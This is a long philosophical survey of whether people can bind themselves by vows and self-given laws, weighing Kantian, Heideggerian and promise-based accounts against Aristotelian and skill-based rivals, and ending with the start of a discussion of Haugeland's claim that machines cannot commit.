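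In *The Sickness unto Death* (1849), the Danish philosopher Søren Kierkegaard compares a man who wants to be entirely his own creation to a king in a country where rebellion is always legitimate. The king can issue any decree, but because he is also the whole population, it lasts only until he changes his mind. In 1958, Anscombe objected more bluntly that it is absurd to speak of legislating for oneself. She compared it to calling each of a man's decisions a vote, which he always wins by one to nil. In her view, legislation requires a legislator with superior power.

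The first good defence of self-legislation came from Cohen, who was critical of Korsgaard's theory but thought Hobbes was wrong to treat someone who can free himself as already free. If a king forbids everyone to drop litter, the law binds him too until he repeals it. Cohen added that the power of repeal still matters, because a king who can free himself at will cannot complain that he is unfree.

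Rouse used Kierkegaard's comparison against Haugeland. As Crowell reports, Haugeland wrote that the authority of an existential commitment "comes from nowhere other than itself", and Rouse answered that such a commitment could have only the semblance of authority. Suppose somebody asks Anna why she should not let a rook move diagonally just once. She can say that she would no longer be playing chess. If he asks why she should go on playing chess, she can say only that she is committed to it, and she could give up that commitment this afternoon. Rouse thinks Haugeland should have started by asking how something already at stake in our situation has a hold on us, rather than how we come to commit ourselves to it. For example, a violinist who joins an orchestra finds there is already a performance to get right.

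### Why this law and not another?

Another difficulty, now known as the "Kantian paradox", is how self-binding could begin. If a person imposes a law on herself, she presumably needs a reason to do so. Without one, her choice is arbitrary, but if she has one, something she did not impose on herself was already guiding her. *Autonomy Without Paradox* (Kleingeld and Willaschek 2019) quotes a statement of the problem by the Hegel scholar Terry Pinkard.

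Nadia can admit that she had a reason for her vow, perhaps that people should develop their talents. Without a reason, the vow would be as arbitrary as a vow to touch every lamp-post in her street. The paradox is a problem only for someone who holds that *all* norms are self-imposed, because then the norm about talents must be self-imposed too, and so must whatever supports it. O'Shea raises a version of this objection against Korsgaard, whose young man needed some standard for deciding whether to join the Mafia.

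The two difficulties make each other worse. If someone adopted a law for no reason, she can drop it for no reason, so an arbitrary beginning makes release look easy. But a good reply to one difficulty may not help with the other. We can know why Nadia took up the piano without knowing what stops her from giving it up.

### Breaking a vow and taking it back

Rosati, in *The Importance of Self-Promises*, denies that the power to cancel a promise makes it empty. Nadia's teacher might readily release her from her promise to practise if she rang him. But if she neither practised nor rang, she would still have broken her promise. Rosati thinks the same is true of promises to oneself, which bind a person until she releases herself.

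This reply depends on the difference between breaking a commitment and revoking it. On the Thursday in March, Nadia may think she ought to practise but be unable to face it. If she watches television instead, she breaks her vow without revoking it. In June she may realise that she has never enjoyed playing and only wanted to please her mother. If she then sells the piano, she revokes the vow, and she need not be doing anything wrong. If breaking a vow to oneself were the same as revoking it, nobody could fail to keep one, but people do fail, and usually know it.

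Logic supports Rosati here. Muñoz, in *The Paradox of Duties to Oneself*, translates Hobbes's dictum into deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission. If the diamond means "it is permissible that", the dictum becomes:

◊◊p → ◊p

Muñoz refutes the principle that if it is permissible to make something permissible, then it is permissible already. He may ask his neighbour Carol to lend him her bicycle, and if she agrees he may ride it, but it does not follow that he may ride it without asking. *Promises, Commitments, and the Nature of Obligation* argues that people can even have obligations to others while keeping the power to release themselves. Someone who tells a friend "I'll come on Friday unless I ring first" seems to have such an obligation. She can release herself by ringing, but if she stays at home without ringing, she has let her friend down.

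So a bond that one can cancel can still be a bond, but critics can ask how much it is worth. Muñoz borrows the example of a door that unlocks itself whenever anyone tries to open it, which may well be locked but will never keep anybody in.

Muñoz accepts most of this criticism. The law against litter gives the king a reason not to drop his sweet wrapper without first changing the law, but no reason to keep the wrapper. Muñoz thinks that a duty one can easily waive likewise gives one no reason to comply with it. He defends this with a principle he calls Stability: the force of a reason against an action cannot depend on one's not doing the action. If choosing television is enough to cancel Nadia's vow, the vow counts against television only as long as she does not choose it. A consideration that disappears as soon as she decides to ignore it could not have persuaded her to practise.

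Muñoz has shown that people can have duties to themselves, but only by conceding that these duties do not bind in Schaab's sense, which means giving a person a reason. He suggests that they have another use. Suppose Amanda could save a stranger by letting her own arm be crushed, and she refuses. Muñoz thinks she can defend herself by citing her right against herself not to be harmed, even though she could have waived it. Schaab objects that this defence is circular, since the right exists only because she is unwilling to waive it. Even if the defence worked, it would make a duty to oneself a kind of permission, which does not explain how Nadia could commit herself to scales.

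Schaab also thinks that Muñoz has conceded too much. In one of Muñoz's examples, someone has promised to drive a friend home from the airport, and the friend would gladly release him if he asked. Muñoz says that the promise gives him no reason to make the drive. But only asking would release him, so if he simply stays at home while his friend waits at the arrivals gate, he has broken the promise.

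Whether Nadia's case is similar depends on whether she releases herself by choosing to skip her practice. Schaab describes a painter, Francis, who destroys his masterpiece because his contemptuous brother has ridiculed it, then blames himself. If destroying the painting had released him from any duty not to destroy it, his self-blame would make no sense. Francis seems to feel that he has betrayed himself, though a sceptic could say he merely regrets a stupid act. People do distinguish betraying themselves from regretting a bad purchase.

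The philosopher Yuliya Kanygina explains why not every choice releases the person who makes it. Consent to surgery does not count if the patient is drunk or badly confused, and Kanygina thinks releasing oneself also takes some care. In her example, a medical student injects himself with an experimental drug in a fit of bravado, while a leading scientist takes the same drug after deciding that the possible discovery is worth the risk. Only the scientist has released herself from her duty not to harm herself. By this standard, Nadia does not cancel her vow by reaching for the remote control. If she thought about it honestly on Thursday evening and decided to give up the piano, she would cancel it, which seems right.

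However, Nadia could not honestly cancel the vow for Thursday and renew it on Friday, because a vow to practise every day except when she would rather not would not bind her to anything. Haugeland said that commitments in general have to be resilient, and this is true of vows too. Nadia can always release herself from the vow, but only by giving up the whole undertaking, and on most evenings she does not want to do that.

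### Why make promises to oneself?

Rosati describes the other half of a dilemma, which is that promises to oneself seem unimportant even if they are possible. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she thinks a person who makes such a promise risks her authority over herself. If Nadia keeps breaking her word to herself, she will stop taking it seriously and lose a way of running her own life.

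In *Promising Ourselves, Promising Others* (2015), Dannenberg answers by drawing on Friedrich Nietzsche's idea of a "memory of the will". On this view, promising oneself something is an activity of the will that preserves and protects what one values, and it need not show an unflattering lack of trust in oneself. In January Nadia sees clearly how much she cares about music, but by a tired evening in March she may have lost sight of it. Her vow preserves her January resolve for that evening, when she needs it.

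This describes well why people make vows, and it fits cases where they rightly drop them. Schaab imagines promising himself to save money for a laptop and then getting a pay rise that lets him buy it at once. He can release himself because he no longer needs the promise to get what he wanted. But the same description suggests that the reason to act may come entirely from the value. If music matters to Nadia as much as she thinks, she has a reason to practise whether or not she vowed to, and the vow may only remind her of it.

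### The keys to one's own handcuffs

The philosopher Paul Schofield doubts that anyone can be bound by a duty she can waive. He compares such a person to a prisoner who holds the keys to her own handcuffs. His solution is that the same person can hold a claim from one point of view and be bound by it from another. A young smoker can imagine herself at sixty, ill and resentful, demanding that she stop. She cannot yet speak from that older point of view, so she cannot now waive the demand.

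Muñoz objects that this would forbid sensible sacrifices. He agrees to have his wisdom teeth out because it will spare him worse pain later, even though he will be groggy and miserable in the dentist's chair. If the patient in the chair were the only one who could consent to that discomfort, it would be wrong to book the appointment. Schofield answers that we may owe our future selves less than we owe other people. Schaab replies that Schofield then needs to explain the difference, since his whole idea was that the two cases are alike.

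Our choices also affect what we will later care about. If Nadia never practises, she may have no interest in music at sixty and so nothing to reproach herself for. If she does care, she could make the same complaint whether or not she made a vow that January. Schofield's theory may explain why young people should look after their lungs, but not what a vow adds.

If the claim belonged instead to Nadia as she was on New Year's Day, the vow would make a difference, but it would be far too strict. By March, her January self could no longer be asked to release her, so nobody could release her from the vow, even if she broke her wrist.

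Schaab's own account lets a person hold a claim on herself in the present, as the occupant of a particular role. He argues for this through a series of cases. Suppose he wants to play video games today but in two months will wish he had worked on a philosophy paper. Schofield accepts that his later self's demand can bind him. Now suppose the later self could travel back in time and release him. He would still be bound until that happened, just as he is bound to other people who could release him. The same should be true if the later self could release him by telepathy. Finally, suppose he holds both points of view today, because he is both a gamer and a philosopher. He can then demand, as a philosopher, that he work on the paper, and he can release himself from that demand only as a philosopher.

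The last step is the weakest. A later self who sends messages through time might refuse to release him, whereas the man with two roles can decide for himself when to think as a philosopher. Schaab answers that a release must rest on a reason that counts from the relevant point of view, and wanting to play a game is no reason for a philosopher to abandon a paper. This does limit how people can release themselves. As a pianist, Nadia might release herself because her wrist hurts, but not because she wants to watch television.

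Schaab also thinks the handcuffs are a bad comparison. Handcuffs hold a prisoner by force, while a duty engages a person's ability to see why she should comply. The difference is like that between tying Ulysses to the mast and letting him promise the crew to hold the course. He would be able to break the promise, but that is no objection to it.

Schaab's account still leaves Nadia a way out. As a pianist, she cannot excuse herself for a bad reason, but she can stop being a pianist, and then no one is left in the role that held the claim.

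### A law that nobody enacted

Kleingeld and Willaschek think that the Kantian paradox rests on a misreading of Kant. Most commentators take him to have claimed that people give themselves the Moral Law, meaning the supreme principle of morality, and disagree only about how to understand this claim. Kleingeld and Willaschek argue that he never clearly made it. They distinguish the Moral Law from particular moral laws, such as the law against lying, and hold that Kant's talk of giving laws to oneself concerns only the particular ones.

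Even there, Kant says only that we should act *as if* we were legislating. In one of his examples, a man who needs money is tempted to borrow some by falsely promising to repay it. He should ask whether he could will his principle as a law for everyone, as though he were the lawgiver. He could not, so he must not make the promise. He can regard the law against false promises as his own, since his own reason leads him to it. But he did not invent the test, and he cannot repeal the law, because its force comes from the test, not from anything he decided.

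On this reading, the Moral Law is a principle of practical reason that rests on nothing more basic. Kleingeld and Willaschek compare it to the principle that contradictory statements cannot both be true. Nobody enacted that principle, and Kant speaks of laws of logic without suggesting that they have a legislator. He allows that we may think of God as a moral lawgiver, but only as commanding what would be our duty anyway. If self-legislation explained why the Moral Law binds us, one would expect Kant to mention it in the part of the *Groundwork* that asks this question. Instead, he says there that the law interests us because it is valid for us.

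If they are right, neither difficulty applies to the Moral Law, because nobody adopted it. Nobody needed a reason to adopt it, then, and nobody can take it back. Their reading fits Kant's conviction that morality is unconditional much better than does the idea that morality depends on an act of will.

The comparison with logic is less reassuring to someone who doubts the Moral Law itself. The woman who believed both that her cat was on the mat and that it had run outside would not have committed herself to anything about where it was, but an embezzler who ignores the Moral Law can still make plans and carry them out. Kant held that nobody could justify the law by appeal to anything further, and that it needs no justification because we are aware of it as soon as we consider how to act. But the embezzler will probably deny that he is aware of it.

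Brandom and Korsgaard both look to Kant for the idea that norms get their authority over people from people's own acts or attitudes. If Kleingeld and Willaschek's reading is right, Kant's most important norm does not get its authority that way.

### Making a reason by willing it

*Commitments, Reasons, and the Will* (Chang 2013) gives the will a smaller but more genuine power. Suppose Harry is fifty dollars short of the price of a Broadway ticket. If he is the barista who makes your coffee, you have no particular reason to pay for him, though you may have reason to leave him a good tip. If you have committed yourself to him as a partner, you may have reason to buy his ticket, and even to give him a kidney. In Chang's view, to commit yourself to Harry is to will his needs to be reasons for you, and under the right conditions this makes them so.

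She distinguishes these commitments from promises. A promise needs someone to receive it, but a person can make one of these commitments alone, and even without noticing. In the films she has in mind, a carefree bachelor realises that a certain woman is the one for him. He makes his wedding vows later, and they would seem empty if he had not already made up his mind. People can commit themselves to careers in the same way, but someone from a family of lawyers may drift into the law without ever doing so.

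Chang calls her view "hybrid voluntarism" because she thinks that only some reasons come from the will. This gives her a good answer to the Kantian paradox. After years of an on-and-off relationship with Harry, you may have reasons to commit yourself and reasons not to, with neither set decisive, so either choice would be rational. Your choice is not arbitrary, because you have good reasons for it, but the reasons you already had did not determine it. Nadia could likewise have chosen the cello. Because she has committed herself to the piano, a good piano teacher moving in next door gives her a new reason to book lessons.

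Chang's theory is less help with release. Hobbes argued that whoever can bind can also release, and by the same reasoning, if one act of will creates a reason, another should be able to remove it. Chang could say that a commitment normally lasts, like a state of mind that begins on a certain day and continues, and that a passing mood does not end it. That seems true, but it does not settle whether anyone is at fault for ending a commitment. Chang does not take her kind of commitment to be moral (a person can commit herself to a project of serial murder), so she does not need to think that anyone is.

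Haugeland hoped that things themselves would constrain us in a way that our own will cannot. Kierkegaard's king could declare his decrees a success whenever he liked, but Le Verrier could not do the same for his commitment to Newton's law, because Mercury's orbit did not fit the law. Similarly, if Nadia plays a scale unevenly on the piano, she cannot make it even by deciding that it was.

This shows that a commitment can be demanding, but things resist only someone who is trying to do something with them. Mercury's orbit puts no pressure on an astronomer to keep doing astronomy. Rouse complained that, on Haugeland's account, the planets have authority over Le Verrier only because he is committed to getting them right, and nothing has authority over whether he stays committed.

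Haugeland could also reply that, on his view, being ready to give up a commitment is part of holding it responsibly. A pianist who kept practising after her doctor told her she was ruining her hands would be no more responsible than one who quit on a whim. So a defender of self-binding needs something that makes revoking a commitment well different from revoking it badly, and should not want commitments to be irrevocable.

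### What is left when nothing matters

Crowell thinks Heidegger supplies this. Crowell first concedes much to Rouse. Judith, the teacher who worried about giving marks, has no obligation to be a teacher. If she stopped caring about teaching, it would become just another job, and its standards would no longer bind her. The same is true of every other practical identity. Crowell therefore looks for something that would still bind a person after all of them had lapsed.

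Suppose Judith wakes up one morning and finds that nothing she might be appeals to her. She still knows what teachers, mothers and friends are supposed to do, but none of it draws her. Heidegger called this condition *Angst*, or anxiety. Unlike fear of a dog or a school inspector, it has no particular object. He also connected it with death, which Crowell takes to mean being unable to be anything in particular, rather than the end of a life.

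Even in this condition, Judith still faces the question of who to be, as a stone never does, but she now has no role with which to answer it. According to Heidegger, what she understands about herself at this point takes the form of a call of conscience. She understands that she is "guilty" in an unusual sense: she is responsible for a life whose foundations she did not lay. She did not choose her parents, her native language or the century she was born in, and she will never have power over herself from the ground up. This guilt involves no misdeed, since the standards by which she might have done wrong belong to roles that have stopped mattering.

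The next step depends on the German word *Grund*, which means both "ground" and "reason". The facts of Judith's life are grounds in the sense that they made her who she is. Heidegger says that she must "take over being a ground", which Crowell interprets as having to treat those facts as possible reasons. Her contract runs until July, her pupils have exams in May, and she is exhausted. None of these facts determines what she will do. She cannot avoid letting each of them count or not count, in light of what seems best. If she stays in bed, she has let her exhaustion count for more than the exams.

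Heidegger calls a person resolute when she faces up to this and takes responsibility for what she treats as a reason. She can instead let *das Man* decide, as Ellen does when she marks essays the way one marks essays. But Ellen is still treating her colleagues' habits as a reason, and she is answerable for that whether or not she admits it. Crowell says that a person can choose only whether to treat things as reasons authentically or inauthentically.

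He adds that because people live among others, being responsible for one's reasons includes being answerable to others for them. Judith's pupils and their parents make claims on her. She may reject some of these claims, but she owes them an explanation when she does. She also owes an explanation if she changes her mind about what a teacher or a citizen should be.

This is Crowell's answer to Rouse. People can overthrow a king because he rules by issuing laws, and they can always question his right to issue them. Judith never issued a law requiring her to answer for her reasons, so there is no lawgiver whose authority anyone could question. She can't repeal the requirement either, because she would have to answer for any reasons she gave for repealing it.

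### A bond nobody chose

Crowell criticised Korsgaard for moving from a fact about people, that they need reasons, to a conclusion about what they ought to value. His own argument looks vulnerable to the same criticism. Even if Judith cannot help letting some facts count and others not, it does not obviously follow that she *ought* to answer for how she does it, still less that she owes other people an answer when nobody has asked.

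Crowell replies that Heidegger is describing what it is like to be human, not arguing from a definition of human beings, and that readers can check the description against their own experience. On this description, being human already involves the question of how well or badly one is living, so there is no need to derive a norm from a fact. The description is persuasive for most people most of the time, but it is less clear that it fits someone so numb that nothing seems to her to count for or against anything. Crowell has to say either that she is still answerable, although she would not recognise it, or that she has temporarily ceased to be a self. Her experience could not confirm the first answer, and the second implies that the bond can lapse.

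Even if Crowell is right that everyone is answerable for what he treats as a reason, nobody bound himself to this. Crowell agrees that it is not a matter of self-legislation, but he still calls it self-binding because it belongs to what a self is. This is confusing, because if self-binding means making oneself answerable to a standard by one's own undertaking, being answerable for one's reasons is not an example of it. Like Kleingeld and Willaschek's Kant, Crowell escapes the paradox by basing his account on something that nobody enacted.

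Self-binding still has a place in Crowell's account. The bond that nobody chose leaves many questions open, such as whether to be a teacher or a plumber, and people settle these with commitments of their own. Rouse worried that a person could drop such a commitment without having to answer to anything. If Crowell is right, she can drop it, but the unchosen bond requires her to be able to say why, and some of her reasons will be bad.

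This suggests that Nadia's vow, unlike the value of music alone, requires her to account for a missed evening of piano practice. Before New Year's Day, she could have spent the evening on the cello or on nothing in particular without needing to explain it. Now a broken wrist would excuse her, and so would discovering that she never liked the piano. Being tired on a Thursday might excuse her once, but by the fourth Thursday it would be a poor excuse, and she would know that without being told.

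## The rival view: good character, skill and responsiveness to reasons

Nadia needs her vow because on some evenings she would rather watch television. Someone who loved the piano more would play without thinking about vows, and we would hardly think less of her for it. Philosophers who deny that agents need self-imposed standards have such pianists in mind. On their view, a good agent sees what a situation calls for and does it, and people hold themselves to rules mainly when their character or skill falls short.

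### Giving gladly

In *The Nicomachean Ethics*, written in the fourth century BC, Aristotle argues that moral virtue comes from habit. People learn to build by building, and they become generous by doing what generous people do until it comes easily. A stone, by contrast, naturally falls, and repeatedly throwing it upward can't train it to rise.

Suppose two sisters each give a hundred pounds to a neighbour whose roof has blown off. Clara is glad to help. Ruth is sorry to give up the coat she was going to buy, but she reminds herself that she ought to be generous and hands over the money. Aristotle would call only Clara generous, because he thinks someone who finds it painful to give would prefer the money to the good deed. He treats pleasure and pain as signs of character in general, so someone who resents turning down a third helping is not yet temperate.

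Kant was more sympathetic to people like Ruth. He admired a man with no natural warmth who helps others because it is his duty. Arpaly (2002), in *Moral Worth*, distinguishes this man from another of Kant's examples, a kind man in deep grief who makes himself go out and help anyway. The grieving man's effort shows how much he cares about other people. The cold man has to force himself even on his best days, which suggests that he cares rather little, though he may deserve credit for trying to become better. Aristotle's test therefore needs to be applied with some care, because if Ruth is poor or in mourning, her reluctance is weak evidence of how generous she is.

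Clara's generosity is a kind of disposition, but very different from a thermostat's. Aristotle says that a person acts virtuously only if she knows what she is doing, chooses the act for its own sake, and does so from a firm character. She also has to judge how much to give, to whom and when, and no formula can settle this for her. Similarly, a trainer can't conclude that an athlete should eat six pounds of food just because ten is too much and two too little. Clara might give her neighbour less if he had a rich brother, or nothing if he had destroyed his own roof to claim the insurance. A thermostat responds to only one quantity, which somebody else selected, and can't assess whether there is good reason to heat the room.

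So Clara's giving can be right or wrong, and she chooses it because she thinks it is right. But she did not set the standard, and she does not have to make herself follow it. Aristotle does recommend self-discipline to people who are still learning. He tells them to notice which faults attract them and pull hard the other way, as carpenters do to straighten warped wood. Ruth may need to do this for years, and if it works she will eventually be able to stop.

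The weak point in this picture is upbringing. Aristotle thought that early habits make all the difference, and that a man who has let himself become unjust cannot stop just by wishing to, any more than he can call back a stone he has thrown. If Clara's parents had taught her to be kind to her own sort and despise everyone else, she might do both with equal ease.

### Huck's bad conscience

Huck, the hero of Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*, has had an upbringing of this kind. He is drifting down the Mississippi on a raft with Jim, who is escaping from slavery. Like everyone he knows, Huck thinks that helping an enslaved man escape is stealing from his owner. He looks for an excuse not to turn Jim in, cannot find one, and sets off in a canoe to report him. But when two armed men ask who is on the raft, he tells them it is a white man and lets them believe there is smallpox on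 board. Afterwards he blames himself for being weak and decides he might as well give up trying to be good.

Huck accepts a standard, tries to hold himself to it and, very fortunately, fails. Arpaly thinks he also deserves praise. On her account, a person deserves praise for doing the right thing if she does it for the reasons that make it right, even if she does not realise that they are moral reasons. After days of talking to Jim, who shares his language and superstitions, Huck has come to see him as a person like himself. He has even apologised to Jim, which few white boys of his time would have thought of doing. Huck cannot hand Jim over because he sees him this way, though he never works out what this implies about slavery.

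Holding oneself to a standard and happening to act rightly is not enough either. Arpaly imagines an extremist, Ron, who believes it is wrong to kill Jews but not to kill anyone else. He very much wants to kill Tamara, who is Jewish, but refrains because he wants to do the right thing. Unlike Huck, Ron masters his desire for the sake of a principle. But he deserves no praise for it, because Tamara's being Jewish is not what makes it wrong to kill her.

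Arpaly does not think reliability explains the difference either. Kant described a grocer who charges fair prices because honesty is good for business. She argues that even if the profit motive always led people to act rightly, it would still be an accident that he did. She also imagines Steve, a teacher who has not missed a class in twenty-six years. He deserves credit for his record if it comes from devotion to his pupils, but not if it comes from a blind work ethic that would have made him equally punctual as the manager of children in an unsafe fireworks factory. Her view is a much stronger rival to self-binding than a theory of reliable dispositions would be, because what counts for her is which reasons move a person and how deeply he cares about them.

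Depth of concern matters because people whose concern is shallow are sometimes moved by good reasons too. Joseph Goebbels, the Nazi propaganda minister, confessed in his diaries to bouts of pity for the regime's victims, which he regarded as weakness and overcame without much trouble. Arpaly imagines a tired Goebbels giving in one evening and letting a Jewish acquaintance leave Germany. Like Huck, he would be acting against his principles out of compassion. But he would do so only because he was exhausted, while Huck's compassion is strong enough to override everything he has learned about right and wrong.

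The philosopher Jonathan Bennett thought Huck was merely soft-hearted, and Arpaly agrees that Huck would deserve no praise if his sympathy were like our weakness for animals with big eyes. *Huckleberry Finn and the Motive of Duty Thesis* (2026) argues instead that Huck acts from an implicit commitment to the principle of humanity, so Kant could have praised him too. Brandom also appealed to commitments that people do not know they have, but the appeal is even less plausible here. Huck sincerely rejects the principle when he thinks about it, so it is simpler to say that he responds to Jim.

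Still, the case shows only that one of Huck's good actions did not come from a standard he held himself to. He has many other standards, such as standing by his friends, and he can be ashamed of himself, which a dog cannot. Arpaly also concedes that Huck would be better off with better principles. Someone who mistakes his virtues for vices will probably try to get rid of them, and it is very hard to vote well, for example, if you can't think about moral questions in general terms.

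### What experts stop thinking about

The American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argues that rules also play a temporary part in learning a skill. *Intelligence without representation* (Dreyfus, 2002) describes five stages from novice to expert. A novice driver changes gear at the speed her instructor told her to. After some practice, she goes by the sound of the engine. A competent driver on a slip road works out whether she is going too fast, and then what to do about it. A proficient driver feels that she is going too fast, but still has to decide whether to brake. An expert takes her foot off the accelerator without having to decide. Excellent chess players can choose a move in five to ten seconds without playing much worse, which leaves them almost no time to compare alternatives.

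In *The return of the myth of the mental*, Dreyfus says that self-monitoring is invaluable for learning and for solving problems, but that an expert who starts monitoring herself again gets worse and performs competently at best. Gehrman and Schwenkler report in *Hubert Dreyfus on Practical and Embodied Intelligence* that Dreyfus loved to cite the basketball player Larry Bird, who said he often realised he had passed the ball only a moment afterwards. If Bird did not know he was passing, he was hardly holding himself to a standard for passes.

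Dreyfus's best-known opponent, the philosopher John McDowell, thought that reason permeates even unreflective action. Bird's passes give that view some support. If one of them goes to the wrong team, Bird will call it a bad pass and admit that it was his, though he would never say this of a hiccup. Gehrman and Schwenkler observe that people who discover they have been doing something without noticing usually still recognise the goal as their own. For example, a woman who realises she has been waving her arms may say she was doing it for emphasis.

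Dreyfus was unsure how much awareness an absorbed person has. He sometimes wrote that consciousness comes into play only once the brain has detected that something is wrong. Dan Zahavi asks in *Mindedness, mindlessness and first-person authority* whether skilled action would then involve any experience at all. But elsewhere, as Rousse (2018) points out in *Self-awareness and self-understanding*, Dreyfus called skilful coping a form of awareness. Rousse thinks people express an understanding of who they are in what they do without reflection. For example, it does not occur to him to answer his phone while teaching, because a responsible teacher does not do that. Such an understanding can break down, for instance when someone's habits do not fit the way she thinks of herself, and then she has to reflect to repair it.

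This shows that experts act with some sense of what they are doing and how it could go wrong, but not that they imposed the standard on themselves or have it in mind at the time. Dreyfus's account of learning gives defenders of self-binding stronger support. A beginner whose driving goes badly can say that nobody gave her the right rules. A competent driver has to choose for herself, so she feels responsible when she skids. Dreyfus thinks that learners who refuse this responsibility never become experts. If he is right, the expert driver who lifts her foot off the accelerator without thinking acquired that skill partly by holding herself responsible for her mistakes.

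### Being right without making the rules

Arpaly and Dreyfus describe people who act well, but neither gives a theory of freedom in these works, and Brandom might say they have left out his subject. Philip Pettit and Michael Smith give one in *Freedom in Belief and Desire* (1996). They begin with what people take for granted when they talk seriously to each other. Suppose Maya says the last train leaves at eleven, and Tom shows her a new timetable on which it leaves at half past ten. Tom assumes that there is something Maya ought to believe, that she can recognise this, and that her belief will change as a result. If he discovered that no evidence could change her mind, he would stop arguing and find a way to get her to the station early.

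Pettit and Smith hold that Maya is free in what she believes because she has the capacity to respond to the norms that govern belief. She keeps this capacity even on an evening when she carelessly misreads the timetable. They treat desire the same way. A man who sees that he has drunk enough may still want another glass and pour it, but he is free if he could have brought his desire into line with what he ought to want. The driver rushing to the tobacconist is less free because her addiction has damaged this ability.

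None of this involves legislating. Maya does not decide what a timetable is evidence for, and she could not change it. Pettit and Smith therefore propose replacing the ideal of autonomy with "orthonomy", or right rule, in a passage that *Autonomy and Orthonomy* quotes. Since nobody enacted these norms, the difficulty about release does not arise. The proposal also explains why we can reason with people who have never bound themselves to anything in particular.

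Huck is an awkward case for Pettit and Smith. He thinks he ought to turn Jim in, but his desires do not follow this judgement, so part of the capacity they describe seems to have failed. Yet he wants what he ought to want. If freedom requires that his judgement govern his desires, he was unfree when he saved Jim, but if it requires only that his desires be right, it is unclear what his judgement contributes.

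One might also worry that Maya could be right without ruling herself. Suppose she believes whatever Tom tells her, and Tom is never wrong. The beliefs she got from him would be true, but only as long as he stayed reliable. *Autonomy and Orthonomy* accepts that it is a mistake to value self-rule without asking how well people rule themselves, but it keeps the ideal of autonomy and makes it depend on the capacity to rule oneself well. This position is closer to Pettit and Smith's than the names suggest, because on both views people must be able to see what is right but need not make it right. Pettit and Smith could agree, for example, that Maya needs to be able to read a timetable for herself.

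### Correcting one's own training

Defenders of self-binding reply that good character and skill are only as good as the training that produced them. When the training is bad, someone eventually has to notice and correct it, and it seems that they can do this only by holding themselves to a standard that the training did not give them.

Experts sometimes break with their training. Rousse and Dreyfus (2021), in *Revisiting the Six Stages of Skill Acquisition* (this Dreyfus is Hubert's brother Stuart), stress that experts can do without deliberation only while things are going normally. Their most dramatic example is the 1949 forest fire at Mann Gulch, Montana. The foreman, Wag Dodge, was leading his crew uphill through tall grass with the flames less than two hundred yards behind. He stopped, set fire to the grass in front of him and told the men to lie down in the ashes. They thought he had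 gone mad and ran on, and thirteen of them died, but Dodge survived. Rousse and Dreyfus suggest that he had felt a vague unease about the grass before he saw that he could use it. They do not think he was following a rule, since nobody there had heard of a rule for doing this.

Someone running from a fire doesn't need a theory to see that the plan is failing, but bad training is often much more comfortable, which makes it harder to recognize. Rousse and Dreyfus mention men who sit on trains with their legs spread across the next seat, a habit many boys pick up without being taught. Suppose two such men stop. One stops because other passengers glare at him, and he would start again if they stopped glaring. The other stops because he notices that the woman beside him has nowhere to put her knees. Both have changed their habits, but only the second thinks he was sitting badly before anyone glared.

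A whole profession can be badly trained. Until the 1980s, many surgical teams operated on newborn babies with drugs that kept them still but did little or nothing for pain. Doctors believed newborns hardly felt pain, and feared that a full anaesthetic would kill them. The doctors were skilled and mostly kind, and their patients could not complain. Kanwaljeet Anand, a junior doctor in Oxford, noticed how ill premature babies looked when they came back from surgery. In a trial he and his colleagues published in 1987, babies given a strong painkiller during surgery had fewer complications afterwards.

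Anand plainly judged his training by some standard, but it is less clear that he had to supply it himself. Doctors already gave painkillers to adults, so he could use one part of his training to correct another. Arpaly's view helps explain why he noticed the problem when others did not. She says people learn more about what they care about, as a bird lover will spot a bird on a roof that everybody else walks past.

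A critic of self-binding can go further and treat self-correction as another disposition. The tendency to withhold painkillers from newborns was a first-order disposition. A second-order disposition is a tendency to change first-order dispositions when they work badly. Pettit's humanoids had something like this, and a person who had it would seem to get all the benefits of holding himself to a standard without doing so.

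The value of such a disposition depends greatly on what it responds to. Huck already has one, since his conscience tries to bring his feelings into line with what his neighbours think, and if it had been stronger, Jim would have gone back to slavery. A self-imposed standard would have been no safer, because Huck accepts his neighbours' rule as his own, so either way he needs to be sensitive to the right things. The critic also doesn't need an endless series of higher dispositions, each correcting the one below, because a disposition can correct itself. For example, a doctor who looks only into the mistakes her colleagues point out may notice this about herself and start to look for others.

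The argument about plus and quus is a weaker objection here than it may seem, because the critic can say that something other than dispositions settles what is correct. A baby's pain counted against the old practice even when no doctor was disposed to notice it. The critic still has to explain how Anand could think about pain at all, but that problem is no easier for anyone else.

Lapses are harder for the critic, as when a tired Anna let the rook's illegal move pass. Suppose a nurse who always checks a baby's dose twice gets chatting one night and skips the second check. The dose happens to be right and nobody finds out, yet she thinks she let the baby down. The critic can add that she is disposed to feel bad after a lapse. If he means only an unpleasant jolt that makes her more careful, the feeling works like the strap in Thompson's geometry lessons, and she might be glad to be rid of it.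 If he means that she judges herself to have done wrong, the second-order disposition he attributes to her includes a standard by which she judges herself, so it is no longer an alternative to having one.

So the proposal works only if it includes the thing it was supposed to replace. That thing may still have a natural explanation. Temple (2017), in *Answering Dreyfus's Challenge*, proposes that human rationality develops in steps from abilities that other animals share, beginning with representation and ending with metacognition, or thinking about one's own thoughts. Temple stresses this continuity but still brings in Haugeland's theory of objectivity, because a notion of concepts broad enough to cover animals does not show what is distinctive about human reason. Haugeland's scientist must be ready to give up her standards as well as insist on them, which involves more than adjusting her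 habits.

However, the nurse's case supports self-binding less than its defenders hoped, because she holds herself to a standard that she did not impose. She should have checked the dose again because a wrong one could kill the baby, and that would have been true even if she had never thought about it. An Aristotelian can accept this, and will add that a nurse with a good character rarely has to hold herself to a standard. When she does lapse, on this view, she thinks about the baby rather than about a law she has given herself.

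Responsiveness to reasons is less able to explain cases in which the reasons do not single anyone out. Suppose the baby's mother is frightened, and any of three nurses going off duty could sit with her until morning. They are equally kind and tired, and none of them has to stay. If one tells the mother she will stay, she has a responsibility that the other two do not. She could not have discovered beforehand that it had to be her, however sensitive she was to the mother's needs.

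## Does intelligence need commitment?

A hospital chatbot could also have told the frightened mother that it would stay with her until morning, and it would have done so if the software kept running. Haugeland would still have thought that only the nurse had committed herself to anything. He also made a much stronger claim, that a machine incapable of commitment means nothing by its words, even when it is talking about the weather. *Haugeland's understanding* (Lemelin, 2025) returns to his first statement of this idea, in 1979: "the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers don't give a damn."

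### From being wrong to giving a damn

Intentionality is the property of being about something. The word "milk" on a shopping list is about milk only because people use the word that way, so Haugeland calls its intentionality derivative. Original intentionality does not come from anything else, and some must exist for derivative intentionality to be possible. Haugeland's chapter *Authentic intentionality* (2002) addresses philosophers who think the mind is a kind of computer. Thinking presupposes intentionality, so they have to explain how computation could have it.

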